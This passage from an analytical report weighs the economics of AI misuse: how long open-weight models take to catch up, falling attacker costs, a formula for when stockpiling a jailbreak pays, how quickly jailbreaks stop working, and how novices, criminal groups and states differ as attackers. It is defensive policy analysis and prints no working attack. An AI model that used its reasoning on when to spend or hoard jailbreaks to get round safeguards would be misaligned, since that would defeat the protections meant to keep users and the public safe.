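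The invented 300-request project shows why the preparation matters more than the delay. In that example, AI without safeguards added 153 deaths a year. If every model that could do the job had perfect safeguards, but an equivalent open-weight model came out five months later, the safeguards would prevent about 64 deaths in total. If defenders used those five months to halve the added harm, they would prevent about 76 deaths in every following year.

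Five months is enough to install software updates, but few governments could develop a vaccine or rebuild a power grid's security in that time. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several new threats arrive together. One buffer has probably ended already. In February 2025 OpenAI judged that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as the signal to start preparing. Given the lags in the table, open-weight models would have caught up with those models by about the end of 2025.

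### Waiting for a lower price or a better model

Attackers can save money by waiting for models to get cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar ability released five months later. A 45-fold fall like this would take about eight years under the rule cryptographers used for key lengths, which assumes that costs halve every 18 months. The case is extreme, since GLM-5.2 was only about 2.5 times cheaper than the closed model it matched. Both comparisons use advertised prices.

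The cost of defeating the strongest safeguards has risen, as the Institute's two timed tests showed. So a defender can truthfully report that its models are getting harder to break, even as the same help gets cheaper elsewhere.

Attackers may also have a reason to keep a good jailbreak in reserve. Using it now risks exposing it, and a later model could do more with it. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* works out when waiting pays. It assumes that the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, and that the value of using one grows by its original amount each time the models' abilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with using the jailbreak today, is then

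U = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor falls as the attacker waits and the second rises. The product is largest when

Δ = *h*/ln 2 − τ

or at once, if that number is negative. The post takes τ as 4.3 months, from METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete. Waiting then pays only if the jailbreak's half-life exceeds about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Chance that it still works | Expected value compared with using it today |
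|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months or less | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

The results depend on how value grows. If the value of a jailbreak doubled whenever ability doubled, an attacker with a half-life above 4.3 months would gain by waiting forever, and no real attacker does that. The formula also ignores how urgently an attacker needs money. A gang that has to pay salaries will wait less than the table implies, and a state may wait longer.

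Nobody has measured the half-life of an unused jailbreak. A company that never sees a method cannot patch it deliberately, but may block the method by accident when it retrains a classifier. States stockpile flaws in ordinary software, and the post cites an estimate that half of these flaws survive for about five years before someone else discovers and discloses them. Jailbreaks probably stop working sooner at companies that retrain their safeguards often, and last longer at companies that still release models vulnerable to well-known tricks.

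If some capable groups have not yet attacked, the attacks that companies detect understate what attackers could do. The post says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it offers no direct evidence, and a successful stockpile would leave none. It adds that other capable groups may not have started looking for jailbreaks because current models are not yet useful enough to them.

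Defenders benefit somewhat when an attacker holds a jailbreak in reserve, because it harms nobody until it is used and may stop working before then. Waiting also affects how much a bounty has to pay. Someone who expects a jailbreak to have a half-life of a year would want almost twice its present value to give it up.

### Which failures matter for which attackers

Novices gain most from copied jailbreaks and open-weight models, since both replace the skill they lack. A safeguard that took a red team seven hours to break therefore stops a novice only until a working method circulates or an open model can do the same job, which may take only months at current lags. Money is a minor obstacle for novices, and they have no stock of methods to hold back. The main remaining obstacle is work that no file can do for them, such as growing cells.

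The market for services matters most to criminal groups. They can share profits with suppliers and move to a cheaper model that is good enough. Fast patches and repeated bans turn a one-time purchase into a recurring expense, so they hurt these groups more than the price of a first jailbreak. Terrorist groups can use shared methods and visiting trainers, as Boko Haram did, but they have more trouble buying help openly meant for killing.

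States can lease, steal or develop nearly anything on sale, so the lag of open models matters little to them. A cost threshold fails against states mainly because the tools they already have cost little to reuse, and because they can save their best methods for an important target. A defender who wants to make a state's attack more expensive has to raise the chance of catching it, since each discovery forces the state to replace a tool.
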